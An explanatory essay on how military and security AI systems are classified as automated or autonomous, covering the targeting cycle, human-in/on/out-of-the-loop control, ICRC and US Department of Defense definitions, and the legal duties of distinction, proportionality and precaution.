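# Automated and Autonomous Systems in Military and Security AI, and the Role of the Human in the Loop

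## How a decision to use force is made, and where a person can stand in it

Armed forces and security services use computers at almost every stage of finding, identifying and attacking a target. Automated systems follow explicit rules that someone set in advance. The word "autonomous" has rival definitions. Some writers reserve it for machines that reason towards a goal, while others apply it to any machine that acts without a person. Governments and militaries usually describe the person's place as in, on or out of "the loop". These terms leave open whether the person controls what happens, and much of the argument about military AI is about that question.

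### An aircraft approaches a ship

In a hypothetical case, a warship is patrolling near a busy air corridor in wartime when its radar picks up an aircraft 100 kilometres away. The aircraft is flying straight at the ship at 250 metres per second and doesn't answer radio calls. If nothing changes, it will be overhead in 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. In that time, the crew has to identify the aircraft and decide whether to shoot at it.

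The US military breaks an engagement like this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to an October 1996 speech in which the Air Force's chief of staff predicted it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what each step has to produce. The manual covers air operations centres, but the steps also apply to ships.

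Finding means detecting something that might be a target. An echo stands out from the clutter of waves and weather, and the ship's computer gives it a track number. At this point, the crew only has something to examine more closely.

To fix is to identify the object and locate it precisely enough to shoot at. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether an aircraft is friend, foe or neutral, what type it is, and, where anyone can tell, what it intends. The evidence gets weaker with each level. An electronic query that friendly transponders answer automatically may settle the first, although silence could also mean a broken transponder. A camera or the aircraft's own radar emissions may settle the second. The crew has little evidence of intent except the aircraft's course relative to the ship, and an airliner with a navigation fault could fly the same course as an attacker.

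Tracking means following the object continuously throughout this process. If the track breaks, the crew may have to fix the aircraft again, or even find it again, because the next echo could come from something else.

The step confusingly named "target" is the decision. Someone decides what effect they want (to warn the aircraft off, jam its radar or shoot it down) and chooses a weapon to achieve it. They check the law, the no-strike list, the likely harm to bystanders and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when it may use force. Then they get approval. The Air Force notes that the target step can be the longest because it has so many requirements.

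To engage is to act on the decision. The crew confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the order goes to whoever operates the weapon. To assess is to check whether the missile hit, whether the aircraft is still coming, and whether anything else was harmed. If the aircraft is still flying, the crew repeats the process.

In real engagements the steps overlap, and an armed drone whose own camera spots the target can find and fix it almost at once. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of one strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a residential neighbourhood. At 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. The assess step is meant to find out whether a strike worked, and this one had not killed Saddam Hussein, whom US soldiers captured alive that December.

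Both cases are examples of dynamic targeting, in which the target turns up too late for the normal planning process. Deliberate targeting is slower. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) describes NATO's version. Staff enter a candidate on a list, gather intelligence on it, check the quality of that intelligence, confirm that the target is lawful, rank it against others and send it up for approval. Even after approval, the people who carry out the strike must confirm that what they have found is the target on the list. Sari concludes that target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates, and that a person or a machine might do the narrowing at many points.

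### What software can do

Software can automate part of every step. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses image recognition to detect and classify objects in drone video and satellite pictures. Other tools compare an object's signature with those of known military equipment, or rank targets by priority. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved harder to automate. According to Sari, no existing system runs the whole selection process from the first intelligence to the final approval.

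The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, runs the whole sequence without operator input during the engagement. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. Its task is narrow, and navies have used guns of this kind mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

The word "hostile" on the ship's display could come from either of two kinds of program. In a hand-written program, an engineer writes the rule, such as marking an object as hostile if it is closing at more than 200 metres per second, is below 3,000 metres and has a silent transponder. Anyone who can read the code can see that rule, but a trained model doesn't contain one. Its engineers start with a large formula that has thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it examples with known answers,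 such as radar traces of airliners and strike aircraft. For each batch of examples, the training program measures the error in the formula's output and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many rounds the engineers stop and install the result. In most models the numbers then stay fixed, though engineers can also build models that keep learning in use. For a new trace the model returns a score, perhaps 0.93 for "strike aircraft", and someone has to choose the score at which the display shows a warning. What the model has learned about aircraft is spread across all its numbers, and its makers may be unable to say which features of the trace produced the 0.93.

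In 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, introduced the idea of a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting a target and engaging it. Engaging simply means applying force. The term separates the functions that raise legal and ethical concerns from those that few people object to automating, such as steering a missile or testing the computer's own circuits. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that someone has already defined, does not count as autonomous.

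"Selecting" is harder to define, and its usage has shifted. As Sari recounts, the ICRC at first listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as separate functions. In 2015 it grouped searching, detecting, identifying and tracking under "selecting". The UN group of experts negotiating over autonomous weapons named three functions in its June 2026 draft: identify, select and engage.

The ship shows why the wording is difficult. If the captain picks out this aircraft on the display and fires a missile that homes in on it, a person has selected the target. If the captain instead sets the gun to fire at anything that comes within a certain range above a certain speed, the captain has chosen a category, and the machine picks out the specific target. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area searching for radars, works in the second way. It compares the emissions it detects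 with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. The ICRC points out that a person who launches such a weapon cannot know beforehand which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

### The loop

The "loop" is an idea from control engineering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) breaks a control loop into three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. One of its examples is an office building whose owner wants it to stay within two degrees of 20°C. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Without this feedback, the system could not respond to a cold night or an open window. A person outside the loop chose the 20°C target.

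The targeting cycle follows the same pattern. Finding, fixing and tracking are sensing, the "target" step is decision-making, engaging is intervention, and assessing feeds the result back to the start. The question about the human's role is whether the path from sensor to weapon runs through a person.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person authorises the action. On the ship, the computer marks the approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends a missile, but does not launch it until an officer approves. If the officer hesitates or is looking at another screen, the missile is not launched.

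With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The crew has switched the ship's defences to automatic, and once the aircraft crosses a set range, the weapon fires unless the officer intervenes. The equipment may be identical to that used with a human in the loop, but the weapon now fires if the officer hesitates, where before it would have held fire. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* calls this arrangement supervisory control and ties it to the ability to intervene and switch the system off.

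With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no person authorising or supervising it at the time. If the same radar and missiles were on an uncrewed vessel with no radio link, the system would fire at the aircraft and its owners would find out later. People would still have written or approved the target description, chosen the patrol area and switched the system on. The ICRC holds that humans always make the decision to launch such a weapon and carry out the attack.

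The three terms describe a function more than a whole machine. In all three versions, the ship's computer tracks the aircraft without asking anyone, but that alone doesn't put the human out of the loop. In debates about weapons, the terms normally refer to the critical functions. They don't specify how much the officer knows or how much time the officer has to decide, so a person's presence may not amount to control.

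All three arrangements exist. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about the war in Ukraine, describes two Ukrainian systems with different arrangements. The Avengers platform analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people validate the targets and allocate the munitions, so a human is in the loop. The Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones in the air without a human approving each interception. The article classes it as supervised, which puts the human on the loop. The contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, is the plainest example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. States agreed rules for such mines in 1907, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC also reports that, apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons in use today have an operator who supervises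 them in real time and can intervene.

### Weapons, advice and security software

Discussions of military and security AI involve three kinds of system, which differ in their output. One kind, a weapon, applies force. A weapon system includes the part that does the damage and the sensors, computers and launchers that the weapon needs to work. States that have joined the main treaty on the conduct of war must review a new weapon's legality before adopting it.

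A decision-support system produces information for a person to decide on, such as a label on a map, a ranked list, or a recommended target. Avengers and Maven are examples. Sari defines the category by the requirement that at least one human decision come between the system's output and the use of force. The ICRC leaves these systems out of its analysis of autonomous weapons for the same reason. However, a ship's software for recommending missiles is decision support only while an officer must approve every shot, and it becomes part of a weapon when the crew switches the ship to automatic.

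Security software is the third kind, and it often operates where there is no war. A cyber-defence program monitors network traffic and cuts off connections that resemble intrusions. A border-surveillance system detects moving shapes in camera and radar feeds, classifies them as people, animals or vehicles, and alerts a patrol. Neither fires a weapon, but the first can shut down a service that people depend on and the second can lead to an arrest. The loop terms apply to these systems too, so a human is on the loop if the cyber-defence program blocks a connection at once and an analyst can restore it. In peacetime, national law and human rights law, rather than the law of war, govern these systems.

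### Three legal duties

In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law applies to every attack. The term "attack" includes violence used in defence, so the ship's shot would count. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and three of its duties matter most here.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A fighter jet nearly always qualifies. A civilian lorry qualifies while an army is using it to carry troops, and may stop qualifying an hour later. People's protection can change too. Civilians lose it while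 they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, and the law does not specify how to weigh one against the other. For example, a ship's captain deciding whether to shoot down a bomber above a crowded ferry has to weigh the danger of wreckage falling on the ferry against the danger the bomber poses to the ship.

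Precautions in attack are the feasible steps, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, that an attacker must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do what they can to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and give a warning if the attack may affect civilians and circumstances permit. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, builds in verification by requiring positive identification before any engagement. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the silent aircraft answers the radio and turns out to be an airliner, the captain must call off the shot. If the missile is already in the air and the crew can still divert or destroy it, they must do so.

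## Automated and autonomous as two ways of reaching a decision

The label "hostile" on the ship's display may come from a rule that an engineer wrote or from a model that engineers trained. Many definitions of automated and autonomous systems are based roughly on this difference, but they differ on what a machine has to do to count as autonomous, so one country's military can call a drone autonomous while another's calls it automated.

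### What the definitions require

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how the computer reasons. An automated system follows a clear if-then-else structure and, unless something breaks, gives the same output every time for the same input. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically, using its sensor data to guess at the best course of action, so the same input can produce a range of behaviours over many runs.

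Written rules alone become less adequate as the surroundings become more uncertain. A drone's navigation computer can rely on a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, along with radar and GPS data in flight. A driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. It can't work through every possibility in time, so it takes the path that looks best given the probabilities. Cummings classified even a drone that takes off, photographs a target and flies home by itself as automated, because it doesn't reason during the flight.

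The UK adopted a much more demanding definition of autonomy in 2011, and the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept it. It says an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about a desired state. People may oversee it, but it does not depend on their oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. For example, a commander could tell such an aircraft to keep a strait open to shipping, and it would have to work out how that order applied to a fishing boat drifting towards a tanker. The ministry said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that the UK had no intention of developing them.

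That promise rules out little if the definition excludes everything anyone can build. Wyatt objects in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that the British wording implies something close to general artificial intelligence and leaves out the weapons that states are actually developing. The ministry acknowledged that other states define the term differently, as Article 36 noted at the time in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. The government has since withdrawn the 2017 publication. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected 12 official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* and found that the UK had also adopted NATO's definition while keeping its own. NATO's definition is less demanding and covers a system that decides and acts to reach desired goals, within defined parameters, by a course that may be unpredictable.

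The more recent *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) adds a third category, dividing uncrewed systems into automatic, remote and autonomous. An automatic system carries out a set function when a defined trigger occurs, as a mine does. A person steers a remote system from a distance and decides on targets, even if software keeps the aircraft stable. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings and selects actions towards a programmed goal, without direct human control at the moment of decision. It can also produce responses that nobody explicitly programmed.

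Many systems are hybrids. A remotely piloted aircraft may fly itself to the patrol area, and a missile-defence system may run an automatic intercept sequence after an operator authorises it. Annett and her colleagues worry that labels will mislead commanders. If a drone described as autonomous needs a radio link, its commander will expect too much of it when the enemy jams the signal. If a "remotely operated" vehicle can select targets by itself, its commander may not expect it to start an engagement. They recommend that manuals state which functions are automatic, remote or autonomous, instead of giving the whole machine one label.

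The recommendation is sensible, but the three categories mix two distinctions. "Remote" describes where the person in control is, while "automatic" and "autonomous" mostly describe how the machine reaches its output. A person could remotely operate a vehicle whose camera software uses either written rules or a trained model.

### One alarm, two systems

Suppose the ship's computer follows a written rule to fire at any track that is fast, closing and giving no friendly signal. The silent aircraft approaching the ship meets all three conditions, so the system fires. It would do the same on a quiet day beside a busy airport, because the rule doesn't account for how common attackers are.

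A probabilistic system would start from an estimate of how likely a track is to be hostile before the detector has examined it. This estimate is called the prior. Say it is 2%, and say the detector raises an alarm for 95% of hostile aircraft and also, mistakenly, for 5% of harmless ones. (The figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 tracks, 20 would be hostile and 980 harmless. The detector would raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so the chance that an aircraft is hostile, given an alarm, is 19 out of 68, or about 28%. In the usual notation, this is Bayes' rule:

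P(hostile | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The answer is much lower than 95% because harmless aircraft are 49 times as common as hostile ones, so false alarms from a small share of them can outnumber correct alarms from nearly all the hostile ones. Many people expect a figure nearer 95%, which is the chance of an alarm when an aircraft is hostile.

Whether the system should fire at a 28% chance that the aircraft is hostile depends on a threshold that can't be derived from the radar data. Suppose that shooting down a harmless aircraft is *k* times as bad as letting an attacker through. Firing then does less expected harm than holding fire when *p*, the chance that the aircraft is hostile, is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 75% if shooting down a harmless aircraft is three times as bad, and 10% if letting an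 attacker through is nine times as bad. The table shows what the system does after the same alarm from the same detector.

| Chance of hostility before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | hold | hold | hold |
| 2% | 28% | fire | hold | hold |
| 10% | 68% | fire | fire | hold |
| 20% | 83% | fire | fire | fire |

An intelligence report of an approaching air raid could move the ship from the second row to the fourth. With a 50% threshold, the system would then fire at an aircraft that it would not have fired at an hour earlier, even though the radar trace was the same. If a second detector with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the 28% would become 88%, provided that the two detectors' errors were independent. They would not be independent if both detectors relied on the transponder, since a broken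 transponder would cause both to make the same mistake.

The written rule has error rates as well. If it also fired on 95% of attackers and 5% of harmless aircraft, then at a 2% prior about 72% of the aircraft it fired on would be harmless. Whoever wrote the rule has already made the trade-off between missing attackers and firing on harmless aircraft, perhaps without noticing. With the probabilistic system, someone has to set a prior and a threshold explicitly, which makes the trade-off easier to inspect but adds two numbers that people can get wrong.

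### What a rule can be

People use the word "rule" for at least three things, and they often switch between them when arguing about whether machines follow rules. One is a written instruction that names a condition and an action, such as the ship's rule about fast, closing tracks.

Another is a regularity that a trained model holds indirectly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. If most airliners in the training data climbed steadily and most strike aircraft flew low, the model may score low-flying aircraft as more dangerous. Engineers can infer this by feeding the model made-up traces and seeing how the score changes, but they can't be certain where the regularity stops holding.

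The third is an abstract norm, such as "Treat people with respect", which someone must interpret before it yields an action. Much of the law of war consists of such norms. In *LAWS and the Law* ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy describes three difficulties for a machine that has to follow that law: the heterogeneity, semantic and global reasoning problems.

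Heterogeneity means that laws differ in kind. Some require an action, some forbid one and others permit one. Laws also vary in how general they are. They fall between computer commands, which are so specific that understanding one is the same as knowing how to apply it, and moral principles, which are very general. People mostly handle these differences by intuition, but an engineer has to represent them explicitly.

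The wording of Additional Protocol I illustrates the semantic problem. The protocol requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, a rule that would cover the ship's shot. Depending on the standard of reasonableness, it can be strict or hardly restrain anybody. Schieman points out that the provision's whole effect depends on the word "reasonable", whose meaning rests partly on social norms that vary between communities.

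Global reasoning means fitting many rules together. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously", and the US Army's 1956 manual interpreted this as a ban on assassination, which few readers would infer from the text alone. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles that carry the red cross, while rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be evacuating the wounded, because fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A soldier applying both rules has to know what each is for and how commanders have balanced them.

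An engineer might reply that a weapon needn't understand the law as long as it complies. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that machines might break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, because machines feel no anger or fear. Schieman has some sympathy with the engineer's reply, but doubts that training on examples of lawful conduct would be enough to ensure compliance. The model would learn something very close to the ban on targeting civilians, but its engineers couldn't be sure that it held without exception. The model might learn to avoid civilians in every situation in its training data and still fail in a new one.

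Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the duty of distinction binds the people who attack, not their weapons. A bomb can't distinguish anything, yet using one is lawful if the attacker directs it at a military target and takes the required precautions. Wood is responding to critics such as Human Rights Watch, who object that machines can't reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and would miss the subtle cues that mark out a civilian, a surrendering soldier or a wounded one.

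Wood also thinks the critics exaggerate how much the task depends on judging people's intentions. In a war between regular armies, a weapon aimed at tanks needs to recognise tanks. A soldier who wants to surrender must show it clearly, for instance by dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and some existing machines can recognise such gestures. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise, but the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it expects more of an infantryman clearing a trench than of a pilot overhead. Where fighters wear no uniform, Wood thinks the attacker should often hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. He concedes that a machine may not recognise a lookout or a person directing mortar fire by phone, and a cautious program would then treat them as civilians.

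Wood's hardest case is an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. He stipulates that the target is important enough for up to 20 civilian deaths to be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm obliges the attacker to use the drone.

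This is the most contestable part of Wood's argument. The bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, whereas the drone singles the cleaner out and shoots, and the protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack. Wood replies that the attacker has aimed at the command centre in both cases, and that the drone can't breach the law because it isn't an agent. This reply works if the whole raid is one attack, but if each shot counts separately, an attacker who knows about the mops is in a much weaker position.

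Schieman and Wood disagree less than they seem to. The difficulties Schieman raises arise for a machine that has to apply the law itself. Wood holds that no machine ever has to, because a person interprets the norm and decides where a weapon with known faults may operate. That person must still know the faults well enough to make this decision, which becomes harder the more the weapon's behaviour depends on patterns hidden in its weights.

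### The ladder of skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

Cummings ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, extending a scheme that Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based tasks are at the lowest level. A pilot keeps an aircraft level by comparing the instrument readings with the intended state and correcting the difference, and an autopilot does the same with equations. Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate, as long as the sensors are good enough.

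At the next level, a person follows a stored procedure. When a fire light comes on, the pilot stabilises the aircraft, which is a skill, and then looks up the correct response in the manual. If-then-else programs suit this kind of work, but manuals are never complete, and Cummings sees the need for autonomous behaviour as beginning at this level. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, could land itself if it lost contact, but nobody had shown that it could reason through every situation it might meet.

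Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when no procedure quite fits. In 2009 a US Airways airliner lost both engines after taking off from New York, and its captain had to choose between trying to reach an airport and landing on the Hudson River. He had to picture the state of the aircraft and how each option would unfold. He chose the river, and everyone on board survived. Expertise, the highest level, adds the judgment and intuition needed to make a good decision quickly without comparing every alternative. Cummings gives weapons release as an example of a setting that requires it.

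She wrote in 2017 that computers were not yet capable of knowledge-based reasoning or expertise. Algorithms that learn from data were "inherently brittle", she said, and could not generalise. Her evidence included one image-recognition program that was right 15.8% of the time when choosing from about 22,000 categories, and others that were right 60–70% of the time with 1,000. A drone could not tell from live pictures that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. A year earlier, the Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had listed judgment and intuition among the abilities that machines might acquire in the long term.

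Much of this is now out of date. Schieman already described breakthroughs in image recognition and language, and noted that ChatGPT could complete a range of tasks from plain-language prompts. General-purpose models have since improved greatly and can solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics and programming, so the flat claim that such systems can't generalise no longer holds. Schieman's remark that they struggle beyond their training data is also dated. Wood reports that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and Annett and her colleagues say that drone swarms and vehicles that patrol for long periods are already in use.

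Cummings's question about the drone and the particular person is still hard. Identifying one individual and predicting who will be standing nearby when the missile arrives is harder than recognising a uniform or a pair of raised hands. A model's success at mathematics also does not show how it will perform with a damaged camera and an enemy who is trying to deceive it. The ladder is still useful for describing how uncertain a task is, but it is now a poor guide to which tasks a computer can do.

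### Fixed weights, and machines that only follow rules

A trained model can be completely deterministic, which makes it hard to classify under Cummings's definitions. Once engineers have fixed its weights, a network typically only does arithmetic, so it will return the same score whenever it receives the same radar trace, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. It is automated by the test of repeatable output, yet nobody wrote an if-then rule for it. Conversely, an engineer can write a short, fully readable program that makes a missile swerve according to a random number generator, and its output will vary.

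So written rules and repeatable outputs, which Cummings treats as a pair, do not always occur together. Wood describes AI-enabled weapons as executing processes that are sometimes deterministic and sometimes partly random. Designers may add randomness on purpose, as they usually do in chatbots, which pick each word by chance from the likely ones. Often, though, the variation an observer sees has another cause. The system may have stored something since last time, as with the ship whose prior rose from 2% to 20%, or the input may have changed slightly, since no two radar echoes are identical.

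A small change in the input can also reverse the decision a written rule gives. If the limit is 200 metres per second, an aircraft at 199 is safe and one at 201 is not. But anyone who reads the rule knows where the limit is, whereas engineers testing a trained network have to search by trial for the points where its decision changes, and they may miss some.

Taddeo and Blanchard define the boundary differently. They call an artificial system autonomous if it can change its own internal state without another agent's direct intervention, a definition that a system built on written rules can meet as well as one that learns. They treat adaptability, a system's capacity to change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next, as a separate property. This distinction is useful because a network with fixed weights will respond to a given input next month as it does today, while one that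 keeps learning during a deployment may not. But their definition of autonomy does not depend on whether a person can read the system's rules, and that readability is what drew many writers to the automated category.

Some military writers object that no machine is autonomous. Haider (2012), in *Machines Do Not Think!*, argues that a system that appears autonomous is only automated, because it is bound by its rules, however broad or complex they are. Haider, a German lieutenant colonel, uses autonomy in Kant's sense, as the capacity to deliberate and decide by a moral law that one has given oneself. He points out that a car's navigation system meets the usual technical definition of autonomy, since it replans the route when it meets a traffic jam, but nobody would call it autonomous. He would replace the term with levels of automation, up to "fully automated".

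Haider has good reason to be cautious, because an autonomous weapon in Kant's sense would be responsible for what it did, and he wants a person to keep that responsibility. But his objection explains too little about how machines work. Every program does follow instructions at the level of the processor. In a neural network, those instructions are steps like "multiply these two numbers and add the result to that one", with no reference to aircraft, speed or hostility. Nobody wrote a rule linking a certain kind of trace to the label "hostile", so the captain can't work out which aircraft the computer will label hostile from knowing that it obeys its instructions. The Defense Science Board accepted that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. It still used the word for systems that compose and select their own courses of action towards a goal, though it often preferred to speak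 of autonomous capabilities.

The distinction holds in a narrower form than Cummings's, applied to one function at a time. For each function, an engineer can ask whether somebody wrote down, in terms of targets and circumstances, what the system will do in each case. On the ship, a trained model might score the track, and a written rule might then launch a missile at any score above 0.9. The launch rule is automated, and anyone can read it. The scoring is autonomous in the reasoning sense, even if the weights never change, and most of what the captain would want to know about the decision concerns the scoring. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has activated it, whatever its method of reasoning.

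## Autonomy defined by what the machine does without a person

Definitions like the Pentagon's depend on whether a weapon still needs a person to do anything after it is switched on. If engineers replaced the ship's written rule about fast, closing tracks with a trained model, the gun's classification would not change. It would count as autonomous if it fires by itself, but not if it waits for the officer's approval.

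### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. The definition covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous.

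A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group means particular objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

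The directive also counts many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including some whose seeker (the sensor that finds the target) locks on only after launch. Crews are supposed to follow procedures that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile.

In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's 2026 paper also describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The technology can be crude and doesn't have to involve AI.

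The American and Red Cross definitions sound alike but can classify the same weapon differently. The CBU-105, a bomb that the US used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle, and no person chooses which one it hits. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the Pentagon considers such weapons semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, the type that the CBU-105 releases, as autonomous.

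In 2016 the ICRC explained why it preferred to define autonomy by function rather than intelligence. Many experts had told it that there was no clear technical line between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that both raised the same main legal and ethical questions. It also wanted a definition that covered existing weapons, so that governments could study what made some of them acceptable. Missile-defence guns, for example, had one task, fired mostly at objects, operated within a limited area and time, and had an operator who could switch them off.

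The Pentagon's motives were more practical. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, recounts that by 2009 weapon designers were asking how much autonomy the department would allow, and the department answered with its 2012 directive. The directive aimed to reduce "unintended engagements", attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The 2023 text lists coding errors, jamming, decoys and operators' mistakes among the causes. Any of these can make a very simple program fire at the wrong thing, so a definition based on intelligence would have missed many of the weapons that worried the department.

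### Ten levels, and the trouble with a single number

Both definitions draw one line, between weapons that can select and attack targets alone and weapons that can't. An older approach uses a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed their levels to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not. Writers usually give the scale in a shortened form:

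1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts and then tells the person.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
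9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The human moves from in the loop to on the loop between levels 5 and 6. The scale also distinguishes cases that the loop terms do not. An officer who gets a list of options and one who gets a single recommendation are both in the loop, but the second has less to compare the recommendation with.

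The main objection is that a machine does many things and may do each at a different level. The ship's computer could track aircraft at level 10 and launch missiles at level 5 while a sailor steers the ship by hand at level 1. The captain would learn nothing useful from an average of these levels. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues list as myths the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that its levels are clearly separated. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes a similar point in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017). A weapon may plan its own route and navigate by itself while people decide whether it attacks.

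Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, found this kind of unevenness when she compiled a database of 284 weapon systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries (Conn, 2016, *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*). She coded each system for about 20 capabilities, including navigation, homing and firing. Most "smart" weapons scored highly for moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few, if any, could set goals or make plans.

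The scale works better when applied to one function at a time. Critics complained that it gave engineers no guidance, and Sheridan replied that it was never meant as a design manual. Researchers still build similar scales, such as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which proposes five levels based on the user's role. But even a scale for a single function measures only how work is divided between person and machine. *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, a reader's summary of Paul Scharre's book, describes three independent dimensions of autonomy: the task, the person's relationship to the machine during the task, and the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. The functional definitions use the first two, and definitions based on reasoning use the third.

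### Six hard cases

Because these dimensions are independent, a system can be autonomous under either kind of definition but not the other. In the table, a system is autonomous in the reasoning sense if nobody wrote down what it will do in each case in terms of targets and circumstances.

| System | By reasoning | US directive | ICRC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Automated | Outside its scope, though the wording fits | Autonomous |
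| Mk-24 homing torpedo (1943) | Automated | Semi-autonomous | Unclear |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Close-in ship defence gun, in automatic mode | Automated | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Drone that locks on to a target its pilot chose | Autonomous in tracking, if it uses a trained model | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Language-model agent that proposes targets | Autonomous | Outside its scope, unless part of a weapon system | Not an autonomous weapon |

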